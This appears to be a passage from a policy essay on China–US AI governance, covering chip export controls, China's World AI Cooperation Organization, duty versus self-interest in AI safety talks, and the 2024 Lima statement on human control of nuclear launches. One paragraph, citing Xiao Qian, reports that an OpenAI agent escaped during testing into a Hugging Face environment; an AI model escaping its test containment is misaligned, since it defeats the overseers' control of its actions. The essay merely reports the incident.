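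American officials reply that the controls protect national security and don't stop anyone from talking. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. It also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was also the American representative for the planned AI dialogue, evidently sees no contradiction between the controls and the talks. In May he said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, similarly thinks that talks on AI safety help relations and that Washington should tighten export controls anyway. On the day of the rule's release, Trump said that relations with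 China were very good, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The claim that export controls and talks are compatible is right. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the arms control negotiations of the Cold War, and the two superpowers still signed treaties. China also uses export controls, and since April 2025 it has required licenses for exports of several rare-earth metals that foreign carmakers and arms manufacturers need.

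The appeal to national security is less convincing if it means only that the United States is guarding against particular dangerous uses. The new license requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets, so a Chinese firm that makes hospital software needs a license just as a military contractor does. An earlier BIS chip rule, from January 2026, cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. So Chinese writers are largely correct that Washington wants to stay ahead. Whether that is wrong is a separate question, since American officials regard the lead itself as a source of security, and Chinese officials presumably would too if they had it.

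The January rule also shows that Beijing objects to the conditions on chip sales as well as to refusals. The rule allowed case-by-case licensing of some less advanced chips for sale to China. Reuters reported in May that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. According to Fudan University, the sales required a payment to the US government and testing of the chips in the United States, which made China worry about tampering and hidden access. China also wanted room for its own chipmakers, which had more than 41 percent of the domestic market for AI accelerators in 2025. The Fudan analysis concludes that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, which applies Cai's point about inspection to hardware.

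### Duties to everyone else

Chinese officials often treat restrictions on China and the neglect of poor countries as a single wrong. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that developing countries must have equal access to AI and more say in decisions about it (Zhang, 2023). He also accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological development of others.

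The same two ideas appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government launched in October 2023. The official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also calls for a stronger voice for developing countries, aid to close the gap in AI, and discussion of an international governance body within the United Nations framework.

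The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published on 26 July 2025, goes further into practical help. It links this work to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. The version on the government's website, China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes a clause on building clean power, new networks, data centers and computing power around the world, and on helping the Global South in particular to get and use AI. None of this program depends on an agreement with Washington.

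China has since created an organization for the purpose, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It proposed the organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and ten African states, among others. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

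By November the organization had 38 founding members. On November 6, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement, making China the first member to do so. The organization is not yet fully operating. Guo told reporters that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, according to Xinhua. A commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, cited the ratification, less than four months after the founding, as proof that China acts quickly where global governance lags behind the technology.

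The new body is a real commitment, though it differs somewhat from what the 2023 Initiative described. It respects the purposes of the UN Charter but is an independent organization headquartered in Shanghai, and about a fifth of the UN's 193 member states belong to it.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of AI governance, defended the arrangement in a late July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology. He called it "a complete misconception" that the organization would replace the UN. In his view, the UN has the legitimacy and the power to bring countries together, while the new organization can turn ideas into action. The organization could plausibly do that for training engineers or adapting a model to a neglected language, which a willing group can do on its own. It's less plausible for rules on dangerous models, which would need the United States. Neither Xinhua nor The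 Next Web lists the United States as a member.

Xue also openly acknowledged that China gains from helping. Its companies can find new markets and learn from applications that other countries develop. China can profit from helping and still have a duty to help, but the aid is weak evidence of how it would behave when responsibility went against its interests, for example if it had to delay a successful model.

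Two of Xue's colleagues at Tsinghua, Sun Chenghao and Sun Yuhan, had earlier argued in *Aiding one and all* (Sun and Sun, 2024) that China and the United States have a "common responsibility" to help developing countries share in the gains from AI. They were worried about jobs as well as access. Countries such as Cambodia and Tanzania have hoped to grow by offering cheap labor, as China once did, but investment could return to rich countries that have already automated. They wanted China and the United States to train researchers from poorer countries, build AI infrastructure with them and share computing power. They also wanted the two governments to discuss setting up departments to detect AI risks and accidents, and to have their companies and laboratories exchange experience in preventing them.

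They wrote five months after the Geneva meeting, when joint aid looked at least possible. Less than two years later, Xue said there was little reason to expect more from the United States in this area, and that this made China's leadership "all the more important". China's projects so far are useful but mostly modest. People's Daily Online lists a translation system for earthquake relief in Myanmar, mining software in Thailand, and weather-warning systems for Djibouti and Mongolia.

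The November chip rule bears on the demands for both equality and openness. Indonesia and Brazil, founding members of the Shanghai organization, now need American licenses for advanced chips because of concerns about China. This makes it harder for anyone who relies on American hardware to share computing power with them, as Sun and Sun proposed.

### Whether the duty can lapse

Suppose two factories leak chemicals into a river, and a village downstream drinks the water. If one owner cheats the other in business, the cheated owner has a fair complaint, but he still has to fix his own leaks, because the villagers have done nothing to him.

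Likewise, if China owes other countries a duty to reduce the danger from AI, an American chip rule can't cancel it, because those countries didn't write the rule. Xue's comment about the United States fits this view well, because when one leading country does less, the other has more to do. A duty that China owed only to the United States could reasonably depend on how the United States behaved. But Chinese writers usually describe the duty as one to humanity or to the international community, so they have to accept that American behavior doesn't cancel it.

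American conduct can still change what the duty requires. China can't hold talks with a government that refuses to come, so its duty may only be to make a serious offer. And it may have no duty to slow its own companies if American ones would carry on, since that could do China great harm and make the world little safer. Neither point excuses China from steps it can take alone with little sacrifice, such as testing its models before release.

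It matters a great deal whether equality is a condition for talking or for agreeing. Refusing to talk until Washington lifts its controls would hurt the third countries that would suffer if either side misread an accident. China similarly suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, although it says the two countries share responsibility for climate change too. Suspending talks shows anger quickly but is a poor way to treat a duty to the world.

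Refusing to sign unequal terms is much easier to justify, and Cai asks for little more than that. Her principles describe what guardrails should look like, and she writes that acknowledging competition "is not a rejection of cooperation". The positions of the experts in the People's Daily Online article are less clear. Li Yan wants deeper exchanges "on the basis of mutual trust", which could mean trust has to come first. Chen Qi of Tsinghua wants the two countries to start in less sensitive areas and build trust by working together. Chen's order is better, because governments that already trusted each other would need the talks much less.

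Official behavior in November 2026 was closer to Cai and Chen's view. Neither ministry threatened to suspend the AI dialogue in its reported remarks on the chip rule, and the commerce ministry asked Washington to return to settling differences by consultation. Two days later, with the rule in force, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks while in Shenzhen.

How much equality an agreement needs should depend on what it restrains. A channel for reporting incidents burdens both countries about equally and leaves each free to build what it likes, so China has little reason to delay it over chip controls. But a limit on the size of training runs would make the American lead in computing power permanent by freezing both sides where they stood. China could fairly ask for something in return, and looser chip controls would be an obvious request.

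Whether talks need to be open also depends on what they cover. Fudan University's earlier analysis of the summit, written by researchers at Cai's own center, would leave crisis communication, military risks and the misuse of models to talks between China and the United States, and the sharing of benefits to wider bodies. Kenya doesn't need to be part of a hotline between Beijing and Washington, and it would be worse off if the two waited for the whole UN before setting one up. But it would have a strong claim to take part if they began to write rules about which models Kenyans may use.

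## Doubts that responsibility is a good reason for talks

A government can want talks on AI risk without thinking it has any special duty to hold them, and some of the best Chinese arguments for talks rest mainly on self-interest. Other Chinese writers have suspected since the 2000s that foreigners speak of China's "responsibility" to shift burdens onto it. Skeptics abroad suspect that Beijing likes the word because it brings prestige or because it requires nothing of it.

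### Interest instead of duty

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University published at least four articles in favor of talks in 2026, and duty plays a small part in most of them. In March, in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that the two countries may find it hard to become partners in AI but "share a responsibility" not to become joint contributors to systemic risk, which is a very modest duty. In May, in *Beyond the AI Race*, she used the word "responsibility" only in a heading. She didn't use it at all in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which the American magazine *Foreign Policy* ran on 31 August and in which she calls sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity". Xiao does believe in the duty, since she assigns one to both countries in her article in her center's June collection, but she mostly doesn't rely on it to persuade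 readers.

Her March article suggests a reason. Western governments, she writes, tend to think that rules and openness build trust over time, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. If that is right, an appeal to shared duty will do little to persuade Beijing while relations are bad. Xiao therefore wants cooperation that doesn't require trust and aims only to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

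In May she wrote that calls for sweeping frameworks "may be unrealistic", and proposed starting where the two countries' interests overlap and both clearly face the risk. By the end of August she had a list of proposals, sorted by the three kinds of risk in the International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than 100 experts. To counter misuse by criminals and terrorists, the governments could name the kinds of infrastructure they want to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable operations. For malfunctions, a technical working group could meet regularly to compare testing methods and incident reports. She lists the protection of children and the effects of AI on jobs under systemic risks, and expects these topics to be the least politically sensitive. She would begin with emergency contact points between agencies and leave a full crisis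 mechanism for later, because both governments still lack people who understand the technology.

Xiao also gives a good example of shared interest. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. An American company benefited from a Chinese product, and that benefit is clear without any theory of great-power duty.

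Qi Haotian, a political scientist at Peking University, offers a more general account of when interest is enough. Qi (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), sorts relations between countries over AI by two features of the risk. The level of risk is how bad the harm could be. Qi leaves probability out of it, because that would overlap with his other feature, recognizability, which is how likely people are to identify a particular risk. Testing and audits can often find a faulty algorithm or a data leak. They are much less likely to find harm that builds up slowly, or that appears only when several systems interact. Since a risk can be high or low on each feature, there are four kinds of relationship:

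| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to recognize** | Regulation and control, as with human control over nuclear weapons | Joint development, as with a Chinese–German digital factory |
| **Hard to recognize** | Racing and confrontation, as with AI in military command or autonomous weapons | Cautious separation, as with AI's use of electricity |

Qi calls the relationship over nuclear weapons "negative cooperation". The two sides work together only to avoid a disaster, so they can do it even when they distrust each other. When a serious risk is hard to recognize, each side worries that the other is gaining a hidden advantage, and both speed up. Cooperation also suffers when governments disagree about how serious a risk is. Qi's example is data protection, which China and the European Union treat as a high risk and the United States as a lower one.

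This theory does not depend on duty. Qi mentions a "sense of responsibility" in his conclusion as one of several things that would help, but he derives the four types from the risks alone. The theory is also fairly hopeful, because risks can change type. If researchers find better ways to detect a dangerous ability in a model, a risk that was driving a race may become one that rivals can control together.

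In the nuclear example, the danger of letting a machine decide to launch is easy to recognize, but the danger of software that filters warning data before it reaches a president is much harder to see. Qi also gives military command as an example of racing. In his article for Xiao and colleagues, he accepts that the problem goes well beyond "controlling the button", because AI enters strategic systems at many points. His theory therefore predicts that China and the United States will agree not to let AI make the launch decision, but will compete over most other uses of AI in these systems.

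In that article, Qi also casts doubt on interest as a sufficient reason. He writes that recognizing common risks can't by itself stop a cycle of suspicion, and that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He then says that they should shoulder responsibility jointly. But his practical proposal would suit someone who cared only about interest. He wants a channel used only to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it, and whether it is spreading. Each side would quickly send the time of the incident, the sector affected, its confidence about who was responsible, any signs of faking and the steps it had taken to contain the problem, leaving questions of blame for later.

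### What duty adds

An example with invented figures shows where duty matters. Suppose a round of safety tests costs a country $10 billion and prevents expected losses of $6 billion at home, $6 billion in the other leading country and $10 billion elsewhere. A country that tests alone loses $4 billion. If both agree to test, each spends $10 billion, avoids $12 billion in losses and comes out $2 billion ahead. In this case self-interest is enough reason for both to test, provided that the two governments talk.

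Now suppose each round of tests prevents only $4 billion of losses in each of the two countries, and still $10 billion elsewhere. Under a deal, each country would pay $10 billion for its own round and avoid $8 billion of losses from the two rounds. That would leave it $2 billion worse off, so a selfish government would refuse. But each round would still prevent $18 billion of losses in total for $10 billion. The reason to test in this case is duty, because most of the benefit goes to third countries.

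Duty also gives a government a reason to keep talking when its interests change. A country that pulls far ahead in AI, or that wants to punish the other over an unrelated issue, may decide that it no longer benefits from talks.

Duty helps much less with the risks that Qi expects to cause a race. Even if the Chinese government sincerely felt obliged to slow down, it would have trouble proving this to Washington. That leaves mainly a duty to make the danger easier to recognize, by sharing test methods and reporting accidents.

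So Xiao is probably right that self-interest is the better argument for starting talks between the US and China. Responsibility matters more for deciding what they discuss, since neither government has much selfish reason to raise harms that fall mainly on other people.

The argument from interest also has skeptics. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, likewise thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst dangers was possible. These objections apply to ambitious deals, which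 Xiao doesn't expect either.

If self-interest explains China's behavior, we would expect China to agree fairly readily to incident channels and to measures against terrorists. We would expect it to refuse limits on its own companies unless American companies accept similar ones, and to help third countries mainly where it gains markets or friends. If China acted alone in a way that hurt its own interests and mostly protected other people, that would count against this explanation.

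### "China responsibility theory"

After Robert Zoellick's 2005 "responsible stakeholder" speech, Chinese writers began to discuss what they called "China responsibility theory" (中国责任论, *Zhongguo zeren lun*), the foreign claim that China should do more for the international order. The name resembles "China threat theory", an older Chinese label for foreign warnings about China's rise, and some Chinese writers thought the two had much the same purpose.

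The speech polarized Chinese opinion, according to the scholar Mao Weizhun. He classifies Chinese positions by how nationalist or internationalist they are and by how much they want China to do to fulfill international responsibilities. The first doesn't determine the second. A nationalist might want China to do a great deal because it would serve China, and an internationalist might think the country was still too poor to do much.

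China's poverty was a large part of the case for being suspicious of appeals to responsibility. *China as a responsible stakeholder*, a 2008 talk, describes a country with two official identities, a developing country and a potential world power, and contrasts "Western expectation" with "Chinese capacity". On this view, foreigners treated China as a great power when they wanted it to pay for something, and overlooked that it was still a developing country.

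The other complaint was about who set the standard. The Carnegie Endowment's *China as Responsible Stakeholder* (2007) reports on a debate in which two American analysts assessed whether China was meeting criteria that policymakers were still working out. Aaron Friedberg, an American scholar who had recently advised Vice President Dick Cheney, asked in a 2006 conference paper how anyone should measure China's progress, and whether China could become a responsible stakeholder without reforming its political system. The second question is a reasonable academic one, but a Communist Party official could easily hear it as a demand for regime change.

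Responsibility could also mean being blamed for what other governments did. According to Carnegie Council's *Can "Responsible Stakeholder" Hold?* (2007), a US official told China during Burma's 2007 crackdown on protesters that part of being a big power is that "you will be held responsible for your client states". The official had a point, since China had supported the junta, but China had not ordered the crackdown, and one can see why being a big power seemed to have drawbacks as well as prestige.

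### The same suspicion applied to AI

Chinese writers who call responsibility for AI a foreign trap are hard to find. The closest match concerns military AI. *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (2023), a Tsinghua security center report by Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi, argues that the United States, Europe and other developed countries use the writing of "soft rules", which have no legal force, to build their own advantage. In 2023 the Netherlands hosted a summit on the responsible use of AI in the military, and China later declined to sign the document from the follow-up summit in Seoul.

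On civilian AI, Chinese suspicion is usually directed at American safety rules rather than at the word "responsibility". Xiao reported in March that many in China believe American talk of security hides an intention to contain the country. Cai and the experts in People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) likewise criticize American conduct without disputing great-power responsibility itself.

The change probably has two causes. In the 2000s the calls for China to be responsible came mostly from Americans, but on AI Chinese leaders have claimed the responsibility themselves. Xi's use of the language also makes it awkward for a Chinese scholar to call it a trap, so some scholars may still hold the old suspicion and keep it to themselves.

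Even where the suspicion is correct, a foreigner's bad motives don't cancel a duty to third countries, and neither does a chip rule. The suspicion is much more useful for deciding who should write the rules and how much each country should have to do.

Beijing could also do more to shape the agenda, and it has a strong reason to do so if it worries about burdens set by others. Xiao wrote in August that China had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, and that this left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

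If this suspicion drives Chinese policy, we would expect China to accept duties it helped write and resist similar ones proposed by Washington. We would also expect it to prefer the UN to American-led groups, object to outside inspection, and cite its status as a developing country when a commitment becomes burdensome. If China accepted an American draft with few changes, that would be good evidence that the suspicion had faded.

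### Responsibility as a claim to status

Analysts who see China's appeals to responsibility as a claim to status mostly write about its foreign policy in general, and few seem to have applied the idea to AI in any detail. In *Status Seekers* (2010), the political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko argued that China and Russia would contribute more to solving global problems if the United States found ways to recognize their status.

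This applies easily to AI. When Xi describes China and the United States as the two leading nations in AI, he puts China in a group of two. Since China is far behind in computing power, it gains more from the pairing than the United States does. Talks between the two governments also show other countries which powers matter most. The missing agenda fits this reading rather well, because a government that mainly wanted the meeting itself would have less need of one. It is weak evidence, though, since governments often keep their aims private before a negotiation.

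If Beijing wants status, that could give it a reason to act responsibly on AI, even if it doesn't value responsibility for its own sake. On Bull's account of great powers, wanting recognition is a normal part of claiming the role. But status would encourage good conduct only if other countries could see what China did and gave it credit for that rather than for attending talks.

A government that wants status would probably care a great deal about the rank of the delegations and about appearing as an equal in joint announcements, and be easier to satisfy on substance. It would probably also dislike any arrangement in which American experts assess Chinese models but nobody assesses American ones, even if the assessments were useful to China.

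### Responsibility as cheap talk

A harsher view is that Beijing gives up nothing by using the language of responsibility, so the language is no guide to what it will do. John Lee, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, made an early version of this argument at the start of 2010. In *China Won't Be a 'Responsible Stakeholder'*, he wrote that China had ignored or rebuffed American requests on the value of its currency, North Korea, Iran, climate change and human rights. His list shows that China often refused the United States, but it is weaker evidence about responsibility, since a country can refuse a request from Washington and still do its duty. Chinese writers who complained about "China responsibility theory" objected to this way of judging China.

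China's suspension of nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 is much better evidence. The two governments had held a round of talks on 6 November 2023, and Washington wanted another. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China would "hold off" on the next round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. He added that China was willing to discuss arms control, but only if the United States respected China's "core interests".

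Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the sales that Washington had approved since the November meeting: two packages of military electronics and support worth $300 million and $75 million, $300 million in spare parts for F-16 fighters, and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike. The total is just over $1 billion, though Liang notes that approvals don't always lead to contracts. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April.

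Matthew Miller, a US State Department spokesperson, said China's decision to halt arms control talks over Taiwan "undermines strategic stability" and makes an arms race more likely. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *China says it has halted arms control talks with US over Taiwan* (2024) called it a potentially serious setback because Russia was already refusing such talks with Washington. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024) said the United States had spoiled the atmosphere for talks and was now shifting the blame.

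When China halted nuclear arms talks with the US over weapons sales to Taiwan, its foreign ministry said that the responsibility "fully lies with the US" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). The Chinese word for responsibility, *zeren*, can mean blame as well as duty. The ministry used it to explain why China was leaving talks, while Chinese arguments about AI use it to explain why the two countries should hold them.

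China can partly defend breaking off arms talks over Taiwan. Taiwan matters more to Beijing than almost anything else in foreign policy, and other governments also break off such talks in anger. The United States, for example, suspended its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China also did not stop all discussion of nuclear weapons, since Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of those weapons four months after China broke off the talks.

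Still, China gave up the talks over a few arms packages, a fairly minor provocation. The invasion of Ukraine was a far larger one, and Washington had been selling weapons to Taiwan for decades, including before the November meeting. If a duty to the world counts for much, it should keep a country in talks during a familiar dispute.

Beijing may also have seen little value in the talks from the start. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as China, so China could expect pressure to accept limits while it was still behind. If so, Taiwan was partly a convenient reason to leave. For AI, this would mean that China is more likely to abandon talks about limits on training than to abandon a channel for reporting accidents.

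China could best answer the charge of empty talk by listing sacrifices it had made. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) offers something like such a list. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organization that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, so it has reason to look for hopeful signs. The paper cites China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, its support for an international institution to govern AI, and the founding of a Chinese AI safety institute, CnAISDA, in June 2025. CnAISDA at least requires money and staff. But about thirty countries signed the declaration, and none of these steps required a Chinese company to give up anything it wanted. China would be far more convincing if it held back a commercially promising model because the model had failed a safety test.

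If China's talk of responsibility is empty, its speeches will probably sound the same whatever happens, and its commitments will probably lack dates, numbers and named agencies. China will probably also drop the AI talks when a dispute it cares about more gets worse, as it dropped talks on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on climate change in 2022.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A channel for reporting AI incidents is in China's interest, gives it equal standing with the United States and requires very little of it. Creating one is therefore consistent with all these explanations and also with a sincere sense of duty.

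China's response to the next large American arms sale to Taiwan would be more informative. A misread AI accident would be just as dangerous to China after the sale as before it, so a government that followed its interest in safety would continue the talks, while one that didn't take them seriously would probably suspend them. Continuing them wouldn't prove a sense of duty, since interest alone could explain it.

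Duty is easiest to identify as a motive when an action would benefit other countries at China's expense. For example, China could warn a third country about a dangerous flaw in a popular Chinese model before the developer had fixed it, even though the developer might lose customers to an American rival. China's self-interest and its suspicion of foreign rules are both reasons to stay quiet. A desire for status might be a reason to give the warning, but only if the warning became public.

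## Whether the November 2024 nuclear statement is a precedent

At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably still the clearest limit on the use of AI that the two countries' leaders have agreed on. Sun calls it "a solid foundation" for the next stage of cooperation. If he is right, the two governments have already begun to act on the duties that Chinese writers assign to them. But the statement is only one sentence long, and each government published its own version.

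### The sentence in English and Chinese

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi both "affirmed" the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they did not sign a joint text. The readout's sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, though it comes between a sentence on the risks of AI systems and one on developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

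The English readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words about nuclear weapons but introduces them with a different verb, "stressed". It leaves out the points about the risks of AI systems and about military AI. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both missing points and uses "affirmed". It also lists the nuclear sentence among the "common understandings" reached at the meeting. Without this longer account, anyone comparing the two readouts would reasonably but wrongly conclude that China had refused to endorse the point about military AI.

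The Chinese-language readout, by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, puts the point about nuclear weapons at the end of a long sentence about AI governance: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. A fairly literal translation is "should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The grammar also allows "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would refer to an existing policy. The ministry's English versions support the first reading, and the two differ little in practice. The Chinese text ties the point more closely to AI than the English versions do. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English report, makes the link explicit by adding that humans should have this control "instead of AI", words that are in neither government's readout.

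| Account | Verb for the nuclear point | Risks of AI systems | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed" | Included | Included |
| Chinese-language readout (Han and Yang) | *ying* ("should") | Left out | Left out |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, English readout | "stressed" | Left out | Left out |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, spokesperson's overview | "affirmed" | Included | Included |

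These differences are small by the standards of US–Chinese diplomacy. After Lima, both governments put the same rule on record, and neither added a reservation. Six months earlier, after the Geneva talks on AI, the two sides had published lists of complaints about each other.

In Lima, Xi also listed seven lessons from the previous four years of US–China relations. The last was that both countries should show *daguo dandang*, which the ministry translated as shouldering "the responsibilities of major countries". He connected this with world peace and with not forcing other countries to take sides, but not specifically with the nuclear sentence. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came closer to making that connection when he told reporters that "responsible nuclear powers have an obligation to work towards further steps", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle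 by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

### From Seoul to Lima

The United States had wanted a promise like this for some time but hesitated over where to ask for it. Its February 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI included a clause on human control over nuclear launches, but the revised version that 46 countries supported in November 2023 did not. Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University pointed out the change in a January 2024 article, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They thought Washington had dropped the clause because nuclear forces were too sensitive, AI was too widespread and inspections would be too difficult.

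In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match American promises that AI would never make decisions on nuclear weapons, as OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* (2024) reported. He noted that Britain and France had made similar commitments.

China then passed up a chance to do so. In September 2024 nearly 100 countries attended a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain, and about 60 of them adopted a "Blueprint for Action". China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The document was not binding, though the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) makes it sound stricter. Its wording was broad, however. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons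 Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes it as calling for human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. He wouldn't speak for the Chinese but pointed to the meeting between Xi and Biden a year earlier in Woodside, California: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

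In January 2026, he gave a fuller account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). The statement took more than a year to negotiate, although he wrote that few reasonable people would want to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He described the Chinese as "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing to it with Washington, China would show that it and Russia disagreed on the matter.

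This is one side's account, and Sullivan has some reason to stress how hard his achievement was. If his dates are right, though, China was already negotiating the Lima sentence when it declined the Seoul document, so its refusal was not a rejection of human control over nuclear launches.

It is less clear why China accepted one text and not the other. The Seoul document dealt with military AI in general, and an American ally hosted the summit. In Lima, Xi could agree on the point directly with the American president, which would appeal to a government that cares about its status. The difference in wording is perhaps the best explanation. The Seoul document covered everything that informs a decision on nuclear use, while the Lima statement covered only the decision. China keeps its nuclear command system secret, so it has good reason to prefer the narrower promise.

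### Three systems and one sentence

Militaries could use AI at many points between the first sign of an attack and the launch of a missile. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes three main areas of use: early warning, targeting and decision support. Three hypothetical systems show how much of this the Lima sentence covers.

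The first system authorizes a launch without human approval. It receives reports of an incoming attack, classifies them as true and sends the order to fire. The Lima sentence clearly rules this out, since a machine makes the decision.

The Lima statement still leaves a gap because neither government has defined "human control". The US Defense Department distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must select and authorize each target, from a human "on the loop", who can only step in to stop the machine. If a launch system fired after ten minutes unless an officer canceled the order, one government could call this human control and the other could call it what they had promised to avoid. A president might also switch on an automatic system during a crisis and claim that this was the human decision. Most people would find both claims dishonest, but the Lima text does not rule them out.

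The second system filters early-warning data. Satellites and radars produce far more signals than officers can examine, so the AI passes on only those that look like missiles. The president alone decides whether to fire, so the Lima sentence does not cover this system, even though the system could cause a nuclear war.

If sensors detected 10,000 harmless events in a year without any attack, and the filter mistook one in every 1,000 for a missile, it would be right 99.9 percent of the time but still send ten false alarms up the chain of command. Officers who can examine the original data will probably catch most of these mistakes. If they see only a message that an attack is under way, the president has full control over the decision but very little information to base it on. Setting the filter to pass on fewer alarms would make it more likely to miss a real attack. Engineers also could not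 easily measure how often it would be wrong in a real crisis because, as Su and colleagues point out, there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data.

Something similar happened in 1983, without modern AI. The Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. Humans controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons throughout, and they still would have if Petrov had believed the alarm and his superiors had ordered a launch.

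The third system recommends targets. After an attack, it ranks possible replies and shows the president the best few. The Lima sentence probably requires a person to choose among them, because deciding to use a nuclear weapon normally includes choosing what to hit. It doesn't limit what the machine may recommend or require anyone to explain the ranking. A president with six minutes to choose among three options would have only limited control over the decision. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may receive options that leave out more creative ways to avoid escalation. They may also trust the machine over their own judgment.

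Two wider texts, the Seoul document and the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), deal better with the second and third systems. The resolution, which covers AI in nuclear command systems, calls for human control and oversight of those systems as a whole, not only of the decision to fire.

| System | Lima statement | Seoul document | UN resolution |
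|---|---|---|---|
| AI that authorizes a launch | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI that filters early-warning data | Not covered | Covered, since it informs the decision | Covered, as part of the command system |
| AI that recommends targets | Covers only the final choice | Covered, since it informs the decision | Covered if it belongs to the command system |

The Seoul document covers AI that filters warning data but does not ban it, provided that people stay properly involved. A government that followed the document and used such AI would have to say what proper involvement meant, a question Xi and Biden avoided.

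### Chinese views before and after Lima

Some Chinese specialists expected little before the Lima meeting. Wang and Zhu wrote that China and the United States, as major countries in AI, needed to take on matching responsibilities for governing it, but they doubted that the leading AI powers could soon agree on arms control for AI in strategic decisions. On military matters, they hoped each side would voluntarily be open about its positions and communicate in a crisis. They saw more room for agreement on terrorism, crime and methods for identifying AI-generated videos.

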